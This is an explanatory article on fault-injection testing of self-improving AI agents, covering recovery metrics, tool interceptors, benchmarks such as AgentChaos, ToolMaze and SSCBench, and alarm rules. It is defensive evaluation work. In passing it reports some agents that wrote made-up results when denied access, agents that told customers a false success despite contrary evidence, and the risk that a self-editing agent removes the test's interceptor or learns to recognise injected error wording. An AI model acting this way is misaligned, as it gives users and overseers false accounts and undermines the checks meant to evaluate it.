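# Testing how self-improving AI agents detect and recover from injected faults

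## What a fault-injection test of a self-improving agent measures

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system and recording what happens. Engineers have used it for decades on disks, servers and operating systems. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, systems in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, writing code and acting on the results. A self-improving agent also changes itself by saving things such as notes, skills or rewritten code for use in later tasks. This complicates the test because the agent may learn to handle the fault, or the fault may cause it to store something false and rely on it in later tasks.

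In an experiment from *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote programs that compile a daily report from AppWorld, a simulated set of applications that includes the payment service Venmo. Codex tested and revised each program until its reports were correct on ordinary days. After that, the program ran every day without the agent. The experimenters then changed one default. A request for a list of Venmo transactions had always returned payments in both directions, and now it returned only the payments that the user had sent. This was still a valid list, so the request raised no error, and all eight programs in the test produced wrong reports. Codex could repair such failures when the experimenters called it back, but the programs' own checks had missed most of them.

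### What counts as self-improvement

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, writes the complete state of an agent system at step t as x(t), and each round of improvement as

x(t+1) = Imp(x(t)),

where Imp is the mechanism that turns experience and feedback into changes. The state includes the model's weights and the harness, the surrounding software that determines what the model sees and which actions it can take. A static agent is the special case x(t+1) = x(t). The notation makes it easy to see why faults matter more here. A fault at step t can spoil the task at hand, which can happen to any agent. It can also pass through Imp into x(t+1), and then later tasks inherit the damage even if the tool has long since gone back to normal.

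*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists memory, skills, tools, architecture and model parameters as parts of an agent that can change in this way. Its examples include ExpeL, which extracts reusable insights from past attempts, Voyager, which accumulates executable skills, and WebRL, which trains a model on a curriculum it builds from failed web tasks. Stored data, such as a log file, does not count as a change to the agent if no later run reads it.

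An agent that sees a failing test, edits its answer and passes has corrected that answer, but it may not have learned anything it will use on later tasks. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from long streams of interdependent tasks, distinguishes the two. Among runs that entered a retry, 24.75% eventually passed with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 27.63% with GLM-5.3. These figures measure correction within a task, not whether the agent carried anything useful into the next one. A changed memory file doesn't show that either, because the agent may have recorded the wrong lesson or may never use the right one. The tester has to compare the agent's performance on a later task with that of a copy that retains nothing between tasks.

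Codex in the Venmo case counts as self-improving in this sense, although its weights stayed fixed and the lasting changes were to the program, its checks and its notes. Cao and colleagues also froze each program while they measured its failures, so their faults affected the product of self-improvement while no improvement was under way.

### Fault, failure, repair and recovery

A fault here is a deliberate change to a tool, message, memory, program or environment that can make the agent fail. Whether a change causes a failure depends on the program. In the same catalogue of changes, one made Venmo list the oldest transactions first, and none of the eight programs failed. Another changed how Spotify numbers the pages of a user's liked songs, and two of the eight failed. A good test deliberately includes harmless changes, meaning ones under which the agent still works, because otherwise an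 agent that raises an alarm at every change would look like an excellent detector.

Activation is the moment the fault first affects something the agent receives or does, which can be well after injection. The new Venmo default has no effect until the program next asks for a list, and a corrupted memory entry may sit unread for twenty tasks. If detection delay is measured from injection, it includes time when the agent had nothing to detect.

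Failure means a loss of task performance, or an effect that the task's rules forbid, as scored by something other than the agent. Cao and colleagues count a failure when a program's mean score under the change is less than half its original score, a threshold chosen by convention. Independent scoring is essential because the test also examines the agent's own account of its work. Some failures are easy to see. When the experimenters made a simulated cloud service report the idle share of its processors instead of the busy share, one of seven programs stopped with errors, while five of the other six kept running and failed.

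Detection means raising an alarm. A failure without an alarm is a miss, and an alarm in a run where nothing changed is a false alarm. Repair is a change to the program, memory or weights that lets the agent work again. Recovery means that measured performance returns to a threshold fixed in advance and stays there. Repair and recovery often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the fault is a change to a tool and the tool's owner reverts it, performance recovers without a repair. An agent can also repair its program but keep making errors because of false records the program wrote before the repair. Repair can be tested without detection, as Cao and colleagues did by calling the agent back after every failure, whether or not there was an alarm.

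### Where the method comes from

The basic procedure comes from research on servers. In *Towards Availability Benchmarks*, Brown and Patterson (2000) proposed recording quality of service as a curve over time. They objected to the usual practice of describing a computer by the percentage of time it is up, because a server that refuses requests for two seconds every minute has about the same average as one that goes down for a whole day each month, and no user would think them equivalent.

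The tester first runs a workload several times without faults and computes a 99% confidence interval for normal behaviour. The tester then runs the workload again with injected faults and plots service quality against time, with the normal range drawn on the same graph. Wherever the curve leaves that range, the fault has measurably reduced service quality. The tester can summarise these departures numerically by how often they occur, how long they last and how far they fall outside the range.

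Brown and Patterson tried this on the software in Linux, Solaris and Windows 2000 that spreads data over several disks so that the array survives the loss of any one disk. A PC emulating a disk produced errors on command, and a web-server benchmark supplied the load. In a single-fault workload, they injected one fault into a system in its steady state, allowed no human help, and waited until performance returned, settled at a new level, or stayed at zero for twenty minutes. They aimed each fault at disk blocks in active use, since a fault in an unused block is not activated and cannot cause a failure. A multi-fault workload imitated a whole incident in which a disk fails, the system rebuilds its data onto a spare, the spare fails, and an administrator replaces both.

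The results show why a test should report more than one number. Linux took well over an hour for each rebuild, with no significant drop in the pages served. Solaris took just over ten minutes, but served up to 34% fewer pages than normal during the rebuild. Solaris did better on recovery time and Linux on lost performance, so a test that reports only one of the two has in effect decided in advance which system will look better. A second disk failure during a rebuild destroys the data, so the slower rebuild also carries a greater risk that neither number reflects.

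The three systems also handled minor, transient errors differently. Linux discarded a disk at the first one, while Solaris and Windows ignored most of them. Brown and Patterson compared these policies with the logs of a real array of 368 disks, where 13 disks reported transient hardware errors over 11 months and only two needed replacement. The Linux policy would have discarded 11 sound disks, while the Solaris and Windows policies would most likely have left both bad disks in service. An agent's alarm rule involves the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed faults.

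In a worse incident, the experimenters pulled out a healthy disk during a rebuild, a mistake administrators are known to make. The array should have stopped, but Solaris kept it running on a half-rebuilt spare, and the web server returned garbage. Counting answered requests without checking the answers would not have revealed the failure.

In 2005 Brown and Redlin, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Self-Healing Autonomic Systems*, turned the procedure into a benchmark with a score. They tested the software behind a large business application, with 30 kinds of disturbance that included component shutdowns, data loss, load surges and operator errors. Each disturbance had its own slot of fixed length, with a steady period, then the injection, time for detection and recovery, and another steady period. If the system could not detect or repair the problem, the benchmark imposed a fixed time penalty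 and then ran scripts that stood in for a human administrator. The score for a disturbance was

requests completed in the slot with the disturbance ÷ requests completed in a slot without it,

and a weighted average over the disturbances gave the total. A second score, from a 90-question survey, rated how automatic the response was.

A system without self-healing technology scored 0.79 and one with it scored 0.83, with automation ratings of 0.15 and 0.22. The score is high even without self-healing because the slot includes healthy time before and after the disturbance, and the scripts eventually rescue whatever is stuck. The score also depends on the length of the slot. A complete outage of ten minutes gives 0.80 in a 50-minute slot and 0.90 in a 100-minute one. Tests that reuse this design should therefore fix the slot and the penalty in advance and publish both. The average score also combines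 very different results, since the new technology helped with component shutdowns but led to worse behaviour under some other disturbances.

Brown and Redlin gave two warnings that apply to agents almost unchanged. The first is that a system can heal incompletely. A full cycle bypasses the broken part, repairs it and brings it back into use, but a system that stops after the bypass can score just as well and still be weaker when the next disturbance comes. They suggested further rounds of injection to expose this. An agent that works around a broken tool in one task and stores nothing is in much the same position. The second warning is that a designer can get a good score by adding standby machines. For agents, the equivalent would be extra model calls, a second model that checks the first, or a stock of backups, so testers should report the cost of these extras alongside the score.

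### Why a success rate is not enough

Those servers did not learn, and neither do most agents in published fault tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested fixed agents built on 15 models, using one benchmark of general research questions and another of simulated airline customer service. They argue that agents with the same success rate can behave very differently. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which lets users plan around the gaps, while another fails at random. Failures also differ in severity, since deleting a document is worse than misfiling it. The researchers therefore measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. They found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

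Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without, capped at 1. Most models score close to 1, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of the injected faults, and all of these produce explicit errors. Many faults also never reached the agent. The injector struck 20% of calls, but according to its pseudocode it then retried each of those calls up to three times, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1, so an agent met a fault on roughly 2% of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues note that they did not test changes of API version, the kind of change that broke the Venmo reports.

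The ratio also doesn't measure how long recovery takes. An agent that catches a fault at once and one that catches it after an hour of wasted work both score 1 if both finish. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude mean time to repair because they attribute it to the serving infrastructure, not the agent's behaviour. That is reasonable for a fixed agent, but a self-improving agent does its own repairs, so its evaluation has to include repair time. Their treatment of safety, however, applies directly to self-improving agents. They keep safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

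### The four quantities

A test of a self-improving agent should therefore report detection delay, recovery time, performance loss and safety violations. Suppose the report program runs once a day for ten days, and the Venmo default changes just before the run on day 4. That run requests the list, which activates the fault. A check raises an alarm on day 6, the agent repairs the program overnight, and the reports are correct from day 7 onward.

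Detection delay is the time from a stated starting event to the alarm. Here the starting event is activation, and the delay is two days. Recovery time is the time from activation until performance reaches the threshold and stays there, which takes three days. A single correct report on day 5, followed by another wrong one, would not have counted as recovery.

Performance loss is the gap between performance without the fault and performance with it, added up over a stated period. If q₀(t) is the share of correct reports on day t without the fault and q₁(t) is the share with it, the loss is the sum of q₀(t) − q₁(t) over the ten days. Here the loss is three reports. With no alarm and no repair, it would have been seven and would have kept growing for as long as the test went on.

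Safety violations are effects that the task's rules forbid, and the tester records them independently of the agent. Suppose the program also sends payment reminders, and the rules forbid reminding anyone who has already paid. With incoming payments missing from the list, it would send reminders to people who had paid on time. Each of those reminders is a violation and still counts after the repair on the sixth night.

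## Choosing the faults and injecting them

Anyone planning a test like the Venmo one has to decide where in the system to put the fault, what it does, how long it lasts, what triggers it and what the agent sees when it happens. Details that look minor can change the results a great deal. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Woo, Conde and Reviriego only changed how a tool's error message reached the model and added a sentence of advice. With these changes, one small model passed 43% of its tests with temporary errors, up from 3%.

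Most of the agents in the experiments below do not improve themselves, and none of the experiments measured whether an agent carries a lesson from one faulty task into the next. The experiments therefore cannot show how a self-improving agent's response to faults changes over time. They are still a good guide to building the test, because a fault can be injected in much the same way whether or not the agent learns.

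### Where a fault can enter

Testers most often inject faults at the tool call, where the agent asks an outside program to do something and waits for the answer. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on four simulated services (a calendar, a flight-booking site, a support desk and an online shop) and injected timeouts, refusals, truncated answers and outdated data. The real tool still works behind the fault, so the tester knows what the right answer would have been.

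A fault can also enter between the agent and its language model. AgentChaos, a toolkit released in 2026, patches the HTTP client that the agent uses to contact the model, so it can alter the model's replies without changing the agent's code. For example, it can cut a reply off at 30% of its length or damage a tool call. These faults imitate problems at a model provider. They are harder for the agent to handle than a broken tool because they damage the reasoning it needs to notice the problem.

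In systems made of several agents, testers can also inject faults into the messages that pass between them. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, defined 15 fault types for such systems and injected them in three ways. They rewrote the agents' instructions before work started. They intercepted and changed an agent's output, using another language model when the false version had to be plausible. They also left a message's text unchanged but sent it back to its sender, to the wrong agent, or several times. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for a tester to wait for them in a live system.

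The Venmo default was a change to the rules of the environment. When an interceptor falsifies one tool's reply, the agent can still catch the error by asking another tool, but after a rule change every tool's replies follow the new rule, so a cross-check finds nothing wrong. Testers can also easily pick a change that happens to break one particular program, so they should write environment changes without seeing the programs under test.

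A self-improving agent can also pick up a fault from its own stored memory, but injectors for memory faults are less developed. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a toolkit that injects faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. Memory faults are among the extensions its developers are still working on.

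### How an interceptor works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built an MCP interceptor that acts as a tool server to the agent and as a client to the real server. Every call goes through four steps.

1. The interceptor reads the tool's name and arguments and checks whether the call is a target, meaning one that the tester has chosen to disturb.
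2. It checks the trigger condition, the rule that determines whether a fault is due on this call. Here the rule combines a weighted list of faults, whether an earlier fault is still in force, and a draw from a random-number generator with a fixed seed.
3. If no fault is due, it forwards the call and returns the real answer. To falsify an answer, it forwards the call and alters the reply on the way back. To produce an error, it can reply without contacting the real tool.
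4. It writes what it did to a log, which the tester keeps out of the agent's reach.

In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob, and the database lists one flight at 500 and another at 300. Suppose the tester chooses the flight search as the target and the first search in the task as the trigger, and alters the response only by raising the cheaper flight's price from 300 to 700. An agent that relies on this response will book the 500 flight, and a program that checks the final reservation will record the failure without input from the agent.

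The log should hold both the original and the altered reply. An entry in the AgentChaos log contains the model's original output, the output the agent received, the timing, and a flag showing whether a fault was applied. The tester can use this entry to see when the fault was activated and to check that the altered reply differed from the original.

Step 3 includes an easily overlooked choice about whether to run the tool before returning an error. If the interceptor returns a timeout without contacting the tool, the call has had no effect and the agent can safely try again. But a real payment service may take the money and then time out. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout does not show that an operation failed, and that a second attempt may duplicate it. In Gupta's pseudocode, every fault that a retry can fix returns its error message without running the tool, so a blind retry after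 one of these faults never duplicates the operation. To test for duplicate payments, a tester has to let the call go through and withhold only the reply.

Where the interceptor runs matters more when the agent can rewrite itself. AgentChaos runs inside the agent's process, which is convenient for fixed agents, but an agent that edits its own tool code might remove the interceptor by accident or find the log. Running the interceptor in a separate process that the agent has no permission to change avoids both problems.

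### Errors, missing content and falsehoods

AgentChaos sorts six types of fault into crashes (an error or a timeout), omissions (an empty or truncated reply) and wrong values (garbled characters or the wrong format). Each type can affect either the model's text or its tool calls and comes in four time patterns, which gives 48 configurations. Eight combined faults and nine injected at a chosen position bring the total to 65.

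Truncated replies did the most damage. Agents usually detected more conspicuous faults such as crashes and retried, but truncated replies passed to later steps as if they were complete. Automatic diagnosis correctly identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases. Garbled text reduced the share of tasks solved by less than 7 percentage points, although the toolkit's documentation describes wrong values as the most dangerous category in practice. The effect was probably small because garbled characters and misplaced HTML are easy to spot. Believable falsehoods are harder to spot, but none of the six basic fault types is designed to produce them.

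*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested believable falsehoods with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. An explicit fault produces an error message, while an implicit one produces a well-formed answer with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Either type can be transient or permanent, and each task runs once with each of the four combinations and once without a fault. Across nine models, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures, agents recovered from 81% of explicit transient faults and 38% of explicit permanent ones, but from only about 28% of implicit transient faults and about 18% of implicit permanent ones.

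Other experiments had similar results. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations took ten tests for each type of fault. They passed an average of 9.2 out of ten when the tool failed to run properly and 4.8 when it returned bad data. *ChaosLLM* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which agents coped reasonably well with obvious failures but often gave confident wrong answers when a tool's output was plausible but slightly wrong. A test that injects only crashes will therefore make most agents look more robust than they are.

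An injected falsehood should be plausible. Iannillo and colleagues' interceptor produces "incorrect output" by replacing words at random, which may yield nonsense that no real service would return. The altered flight price works better because it has the right format, is within the normal range and changes the correct answer.

A tester also has to decide how many faults of each type to use. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on reported incidents. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers and had GPT-4o classify them. Two researchers checked a sample of 117. Among the usable failures, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were silently wrong content and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent. People mostly report persistent, reproducible faults, so the team treats this mix as a stress test and not as an estimate of how often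 tools fail in operation.

They then ran 25 tasks on two models and three agent frameworks, with three repetitions and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Under the faults, the average task-completion score from a language-model judge fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten, yet between 88% and 97% of the runs still finished, most of them with an answer.

A realistic mix of faults suits a tester who wants to estimate the average loss under those conditions, but it is a poor way to compare fault types. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired in the experiment were transient or intermittent, far too few to analyse. Equal numbers of each type work better for comparison, if the numbers are large enough. Gupta tested three types separately at 80 episodes each and found that rate limits, which make a service refuse calls that come too often, did the most harm. However, agents passed 75 episodes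 with rate limits, 77 with a mixture, 78 with partial responses and 79 with timeouts, a difference of only four episodes between the worst result and the best.

### How long the fault lasts and what triggers it

A transient fault mainly tests whether the agent tries again, while a permanent one tests whether it can find another route or stop sensibly when there isn't one. Self-improving agents should be tested with both. A permanent fault gives the agent a chance to store a fix that will help with the next task. A transient fault tests whether it draws too broad a lesson from a brief failure. If an agent saves a note after one timeout that the tool is broken, it may avoid a healthy tool for months.

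AgentChaos can inject a fault once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls. Faults on every call did the most damage, reducing the share of tasks solved by up to 62 points and largely erasing the differences between agent designs. Part of this effect is expected, because no design can recover if the model returns an error every time the agent calls it. In that case, the test reveals little about the agent.

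The simplest trigger is a fixed probability of a fault on each call. Gupta's medium setting disturbs 17.5% of calls. Without faults, his simpler agent averaged 2.1 calls for a calendar task and 5.4 for a travel task. At the medium setting, its chance of meeting at least one fault would therefore be roughly 33% on the calendar task and 65% on the travel task. Harder tasks thus get more faults, as do agents that make more calls.

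Learning changes how many calls a self-improving agent makes, and therefore how many faults it meets. An agent that has saved a skill for doing in two calls what once took five will meet fewer faults and look more robust, even if it handles each fault no better than before. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this problem. In the interceptor of Iannillo and colleagues, the faults depend on both the seed and the agent's history of calls, so two agents with the same seed can meet different faults as soon as their calls diverge.

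Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching the fault to a step of the task. They group interchangeable tools, and whichever one the agent calls first receives the fault while the others keep working. Every agent that reaches the step encounters the fault, whatever route it takes, and every model gets the same altered reply.

Time-based triggers suit outages and rule changes, such as a new default that takes effect on day 4. They are more realistic, but a slow agent may reach the tool after the outage has ended and never encounter the fault. For a long series of tasks, a reasonable compromise is to fix in advance the task at which the fault begins and the operation it affects, then get the actual activation time from the log.

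### How the error reaches the model

When a tool fails, the software around the model usually puts the error text where the tool's result would have been. Woo and colleagues tested whether that placement matters, using 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Their scenarios had three kinds of error, each with a known correct response. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the same call. After a faulty argument, it should correct the argument and call again. If permission is refused, it should stop and tell the user.

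When the error appeared in its usual place, five of the six models in the first study repeated the call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error as a note in the user's message. With this change, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary failures and faulty arguments, even without advice on what to do.

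The change had a serious side effect. With the failed call removed, Llama-3.1-8B did not stop after an error it could not fix. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when explicitly told not to call any tool again, but in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed exchange. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the usual placement, in 2% when the failed exchange was missing, and in 100% when the exchange stayed and the message followed in a new turn. Most other models showed little difference between the last two arrangements, so these results don't support a general rule about where to put errors.

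Woo and colleagues also tested the best overall arrangement, with a sentence of advice added, on ToolMaze. It raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state after a long, multi-turn task. In a small trial in which a coding agent was denied access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new arrangement. Without it, the agent did so in 50% to 67% of runs and sometimes wrote a file of made-up results.

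Testers who compare agents should give each one the same error text at the point where the tool returns its result, and publish the exact wording. Any later processing of that text is part of the agent. A self-improving agent that rewrites its surrounding software might learn to restate errors in a more useful form, and the test should give it credit for doing so.

### Checking that the injection is valid

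An injected fault must leave the agent a correct course of action. Zhu and colleagues list every valid sequence of tools before the test, so they know which ones remain after a fault. Some of their tasks have only one valid sequence, and when a permanent fault blocks it, they count a clean stop as success. This is fair as long as the report counts stops separately from completed tasks. Woo and colleagues make the same point about their ToolMaze results, where a pass under a permanent fault means the model stopped.

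Several of the instruction faults in MAS-FIRE are more doubtful. One turns "Sort by revenue descending" into "Organize the data appropriately". An agent that cannot ask the user cannot know which column or order to use. Another sets a 10% discount on orders over $100 but caps the discount at $5. Under faults like these, MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes code, completed at most 13.7% of the tasks it could do without the faults. Some of that loss must come from missing information, so no agent could have avoided it.

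Plausible falsehoods raise a related problem, because the agent needs some evidence that something is wrong. In the flight example, a second search would return the true price, but nothing in the first list gives the agent a reason to search again. If the booking page shows 300 where the search showed 700, a careful agent can notice the mismatch. Without such a clue, the test mostly measures whether the agent happens to search again.

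The tester also has to confirm that the fault reached the agent. In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues assigned to the fault condition, no fault fired. Leaving these runs out raises the drop in the completion score from 60% to 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent never called a tool and still gave a plausible answer. An agent that converts units from memory can score highly on a test of faulty tools without using them. It is best to report both figures, since the agent's behavior partly determines whether a fault fires.

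Logs can also expose mistakes in the injector. The same team designed its intermittent faults to switch on and off at rates drawn from the incident reports, but the finished program fired them much less often, and only six appeared in the log. To check whether the interceptor itself disturbed the agents, the team also ran every task with it in place and no faults active. They found no significant difference from runs without it in 18 comparisons. Runs with no active faults also provide the count of false alarms.

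Finally, the test data should contain no clues that a fault was injected. Iannillo and colleagues' interceptor adds a header to altered replies so that logging software can recognise them, and the tester has to strip that header before the reply reaches the model or a fault detector. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a fault-diagnosis benchmark built on 275 recorded runs. The benchmark's developers cleaned these runs before testing any detector on them, and kept verified labels and matching fault-free runs for scoring.

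Less obvious clues can do just as much harm. With the warning prompt used by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under implicit transient faults rose from 7% to 43%, but the prompt was itself a clue that something would go wrong. They used it only in runs that contained a fault, so the experiment cannot show how many false alarms it would cause in healthy runs. Fixed wording is a particular risk with self-improving agents. If every injected error begins with the same phrase, the agent can save a rule that recognises the phrase and seem to have learned to handle faults. Varying the wording and keeping some versions back for the end of the test guards against this.

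### Do agents that check their own work recover better?

The published results seem to conflict. Gupta compared ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures and revise its approach. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). However, AgentChaos and MAS-FIRE found that designs with repeated checking were more robust.

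In AgentChaos, MapCoder fared worst. It is a pipeline in which a planner, a coder and a debugger work in sequence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, faults lowered the share of programming problems it solved by 49 percentage points on average. The drop was 24 points for MAD (agents that debate), 19 for AutoGen (one agent writes code and another runs it) and 18 for EvoMAC (an iterative team of agents). A single early fault could lower the share a pipeline solved by up to 84 points.

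MAS-FIRE reports a similar contrast. MetaGPT passes work down a fixed line. When the experimenters corrupted the plan, it still completed 44% of the tasks it had completed without the fault when running on DeepSeek-V3, and 56% when running on GPT-5. In Table-Critic, one agent judges each answer and can send it back for revision. With the same kind of fault, it still completed more than 89% of its tasks with either model.

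Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things. ReAct already runs in a loop, so it receives the result of every call and can try again, which a pipeline struggles to do. Gupta's result is about the value of adding reflection to a loop, while the other two studies are mainly about the value of having a loop at all. An agent can therefore benefit from the loop and gain nothing from reflection.

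The type of fault probably explains some of the rest. Gupta's recovery figures count only explicit errors such as timeouts and rate limits, for which a plain retry is often enough. Reflection adds little there and takes more calls. Reflexion made 1.8 extra calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct, and each extra call could meet another fault. A corrupted plan raises no error, so only checking its content will reveal it. MAS-FIRE partly supports this explanation, because even MetaGPT kept over 90% of its tasks when the fault was a badly formed tool call that produced an error message.

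Persistence is a weaker explanation. Gupta's injector makes a new random draw on every call, which favours simple retries, and none of these studies tested Reflexion against a persistent fault. AgentChaos shows that the gap between designs shrinks when faults occur on every call, but that result doesn't show which design would do better against a persistent fault that the agent could work around.

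The designs may also differ less than these results suggest. Assuming Gupta's faults are independent, the 95% interval for the 14-point difference runs from about 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 in ReAct's. MAS-FIRE tested each system on a different benchmark, code for MetaGPT and questions about tables for Table-Critic, so the task may account for part of the gap. The AgentChaos project page reports the same ranking of systems with all four models tested, but its figures for one programming benchmark only partly support this. MapCoder comes last every time, but EvoMAC does best only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and loses more than AutoGen and MAD with each of the other three models. The evidence that pipelines are fragile is good, but it does not establish an order among the iterative designs.

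A checking loop also depends on its checker. In another test, MAS-FIRE told Table-Critic's judge to trust all answers and then put errors into them. The system still solved 6% of the tasks it had solved without these faults when it ran on GPT-5, and 71% when it ran on the weaker DeepSeek-V3, largely because DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the corrupted instruction. A self-improving agent may rewrite its own checks, so a fault that damages them could disable the part that makes iterative designs robust.

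To separate these explanations, a tester would run the same loop with and without reflection, on the same tasks and with the same budget of calls. The faults would be explicit in some runs and implicit in others, and each kind would have a temporary and a lasting form. To test self-improvement, the tester would also have to let one version of the agent keep its reflections for later tasks.

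## Timing detection

Suppose an evaluator tests an airline's customer-service agent with a fault that makes the booking tool report success without changing anything. The evaluator injects the fault at the start of the run. It activates at step 12, when the agent requests a flight change and the tool falsely reports success. At step 14 the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. At step 17 it looks up the reservation, which still shows the old flight, and at step 18 it raises an alarm. The detection delay is 18 steps from injection, six from activation, four from the first use of the false information, and one from the first evidence against it. All four figures are correct, so a detection delay is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which event it is measured from.

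### Five events and four possible delays

The time from injection to activation depends mostly on when the agent reaches the fault. An alarm before activation cannot be a response to the fault, so it should not count as a detection. After activation, the first evidence and the first use can occur in either order, and either may never occur.

Each starting event suits a different question. The delay from activation is the time the agent spent working with the fault undetected. The delay from first use shows whether the alarm came soon enough to prevent a mistake, and is negative if the alarm came before first use. The delay from first evidence shows how quickly the agent reacts once evidence is available, but that evidence often appears only if the agent looks for it. An agent that never checks has no such delay, and leaving its runs out of the average would reward it for not checking.

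Activation is the best choice for the main figure because the injector's log records it and the agent's later actions can't change it. The other times should be reported alongside it. For a self-improving agent, the log needs both a task number and a step number, because the agent may save a false note in one task and first use it twenty tasks later.

### SSCBench: did the evidence arrive in time?

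When an agent repeats a false claim from a broken tool, a tester may conclude that it ignored evidence to the contrary. But perhaps it never saw any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a benchmark to separate these cases. It records three times in each run:

- T_F is the step at which the agent receives the false information, which is the moment of activation.
- T_E is the first step by which valid counterevidence has fully reached the agent.
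- T_S is the first step after T_F at which a message, tool call or handoff depends on the affected fact.

A correct or hedged statement about the fact counts as a use, but a call that only looks it up does not. T_S therefore exists even in runs where the agent does not fall for the fault. The agent had evidence before use if T_E comes before T_S, and only after use if T_E comes later. If T_E never comes, the evidence was absent.

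Valid counterevidence meets five conditions. First, it must be at least as authoritative as the false message. In the airline case, the stored reservation meets this condition because it is at least as authoritative as the tool's success message. Second, the evidence must concern the same booking. Third, its scope must match, which rules out a lookup made before the attempted change or after a later change to the same flights. Fourth, its source must be independent, meaning that the experimenters did not alter it to agree with the false message. Fifth, the evidence must be sufficient to contradict the message, given only what the agent has seen and knows about the task and its tools.

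Testers can easily misjudge when the evidence is sufficient to refute a fault. Another SSCBench fault changes the option recorded for an item in a shop order, such as its size or colour. The product record lists the valid options, but the agent can use it to refute the false one only after identifying the item's product variant. A tester who counted every relevant lookup as counterevidence would set T_E too early.

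The airline example has two runs of the same fault. In Run A, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed before it reads the unchanged reservation. In Run B, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. A test that scores only the claim gives both runs the same result, although the agent ignored evidence only in Run B.

The benchmark uses the retail and airline settings of tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It has 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. The researchers included a case only if they could show a legal series of steps that would let an agent see the counterevidence before using the false information. They tested five fixed agents, each built on a different model, in 1,191 faulted runs. Each agent faced faults only on tasks it had already solved without them, and the false information reached the agent in all but two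 runs.

The main analysis uses one run per case and agent, which gives 141 runs for the false success message. The fault spread in 101 of them, meaning that the agent relied on the message. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the counterevidence, and in 27 it saw it only after first using the message. In the remaining 17, it saw the counterevidence before first use, so only these runs can support a claim that the agent disregarded timely evidence.

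Whether an agent has the evidence before use depends heavily on the agent. GPT-5.6 Luna had it in all 29 of its runs with this fault, while DeepSeek-v4-pro had it in none of its 30. The interface also matters. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, the number of runs with evidence before use fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number that relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115. Testers who compare delays between agents therefore need to keep such cues identical.

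Agents can miss a fault even when they have the evidence to detect it. One fault moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so it conflicted with the outbound flight shown in the same reply. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

Late evidence still had an effect. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence about the booking arrived after use, the agent no longer endorsed the false message at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence arrived before use, the agent still endorsed it at the end. These groups are small and the agents in them differ, so the contrast doesn't show that late evidence works better. It does show that a tester should record separately whether the agent avoided the mistake and whether it later changed its mind. Neither record shows whether the agent corrected what it had already done.

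Automated methods had trouble locating these events. All three human reviewers located the first mistaken use of the false information in 86 runs, and they chose the same step in 84 of them. The best automated method found the exact step in 51% of the runs in its test. A tester who asks a language model to mark the times should check a good sample by hand, because an error of a few steps can be larger than the delay being measured.

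### The price of a quick alarm

SSCBench times events within a single task. Some faults can be detected only over a series of tasks, because they make the agent fail more often but not every time. Healthy agents sometimes fail too, so the tester needs a rule for how many failures justify an alarm.

The classic rule is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. After each task it updates a running sum:

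S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t))).

Here x_t is the result of task t, p₀ is the probability of that result without the fault, and p₁ is its probability with the fault. The logarithm, called the log-likelihood ratio, is positive when the result is more likely with the fault and negative when it is less likely. The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long healthy period does not delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold h.

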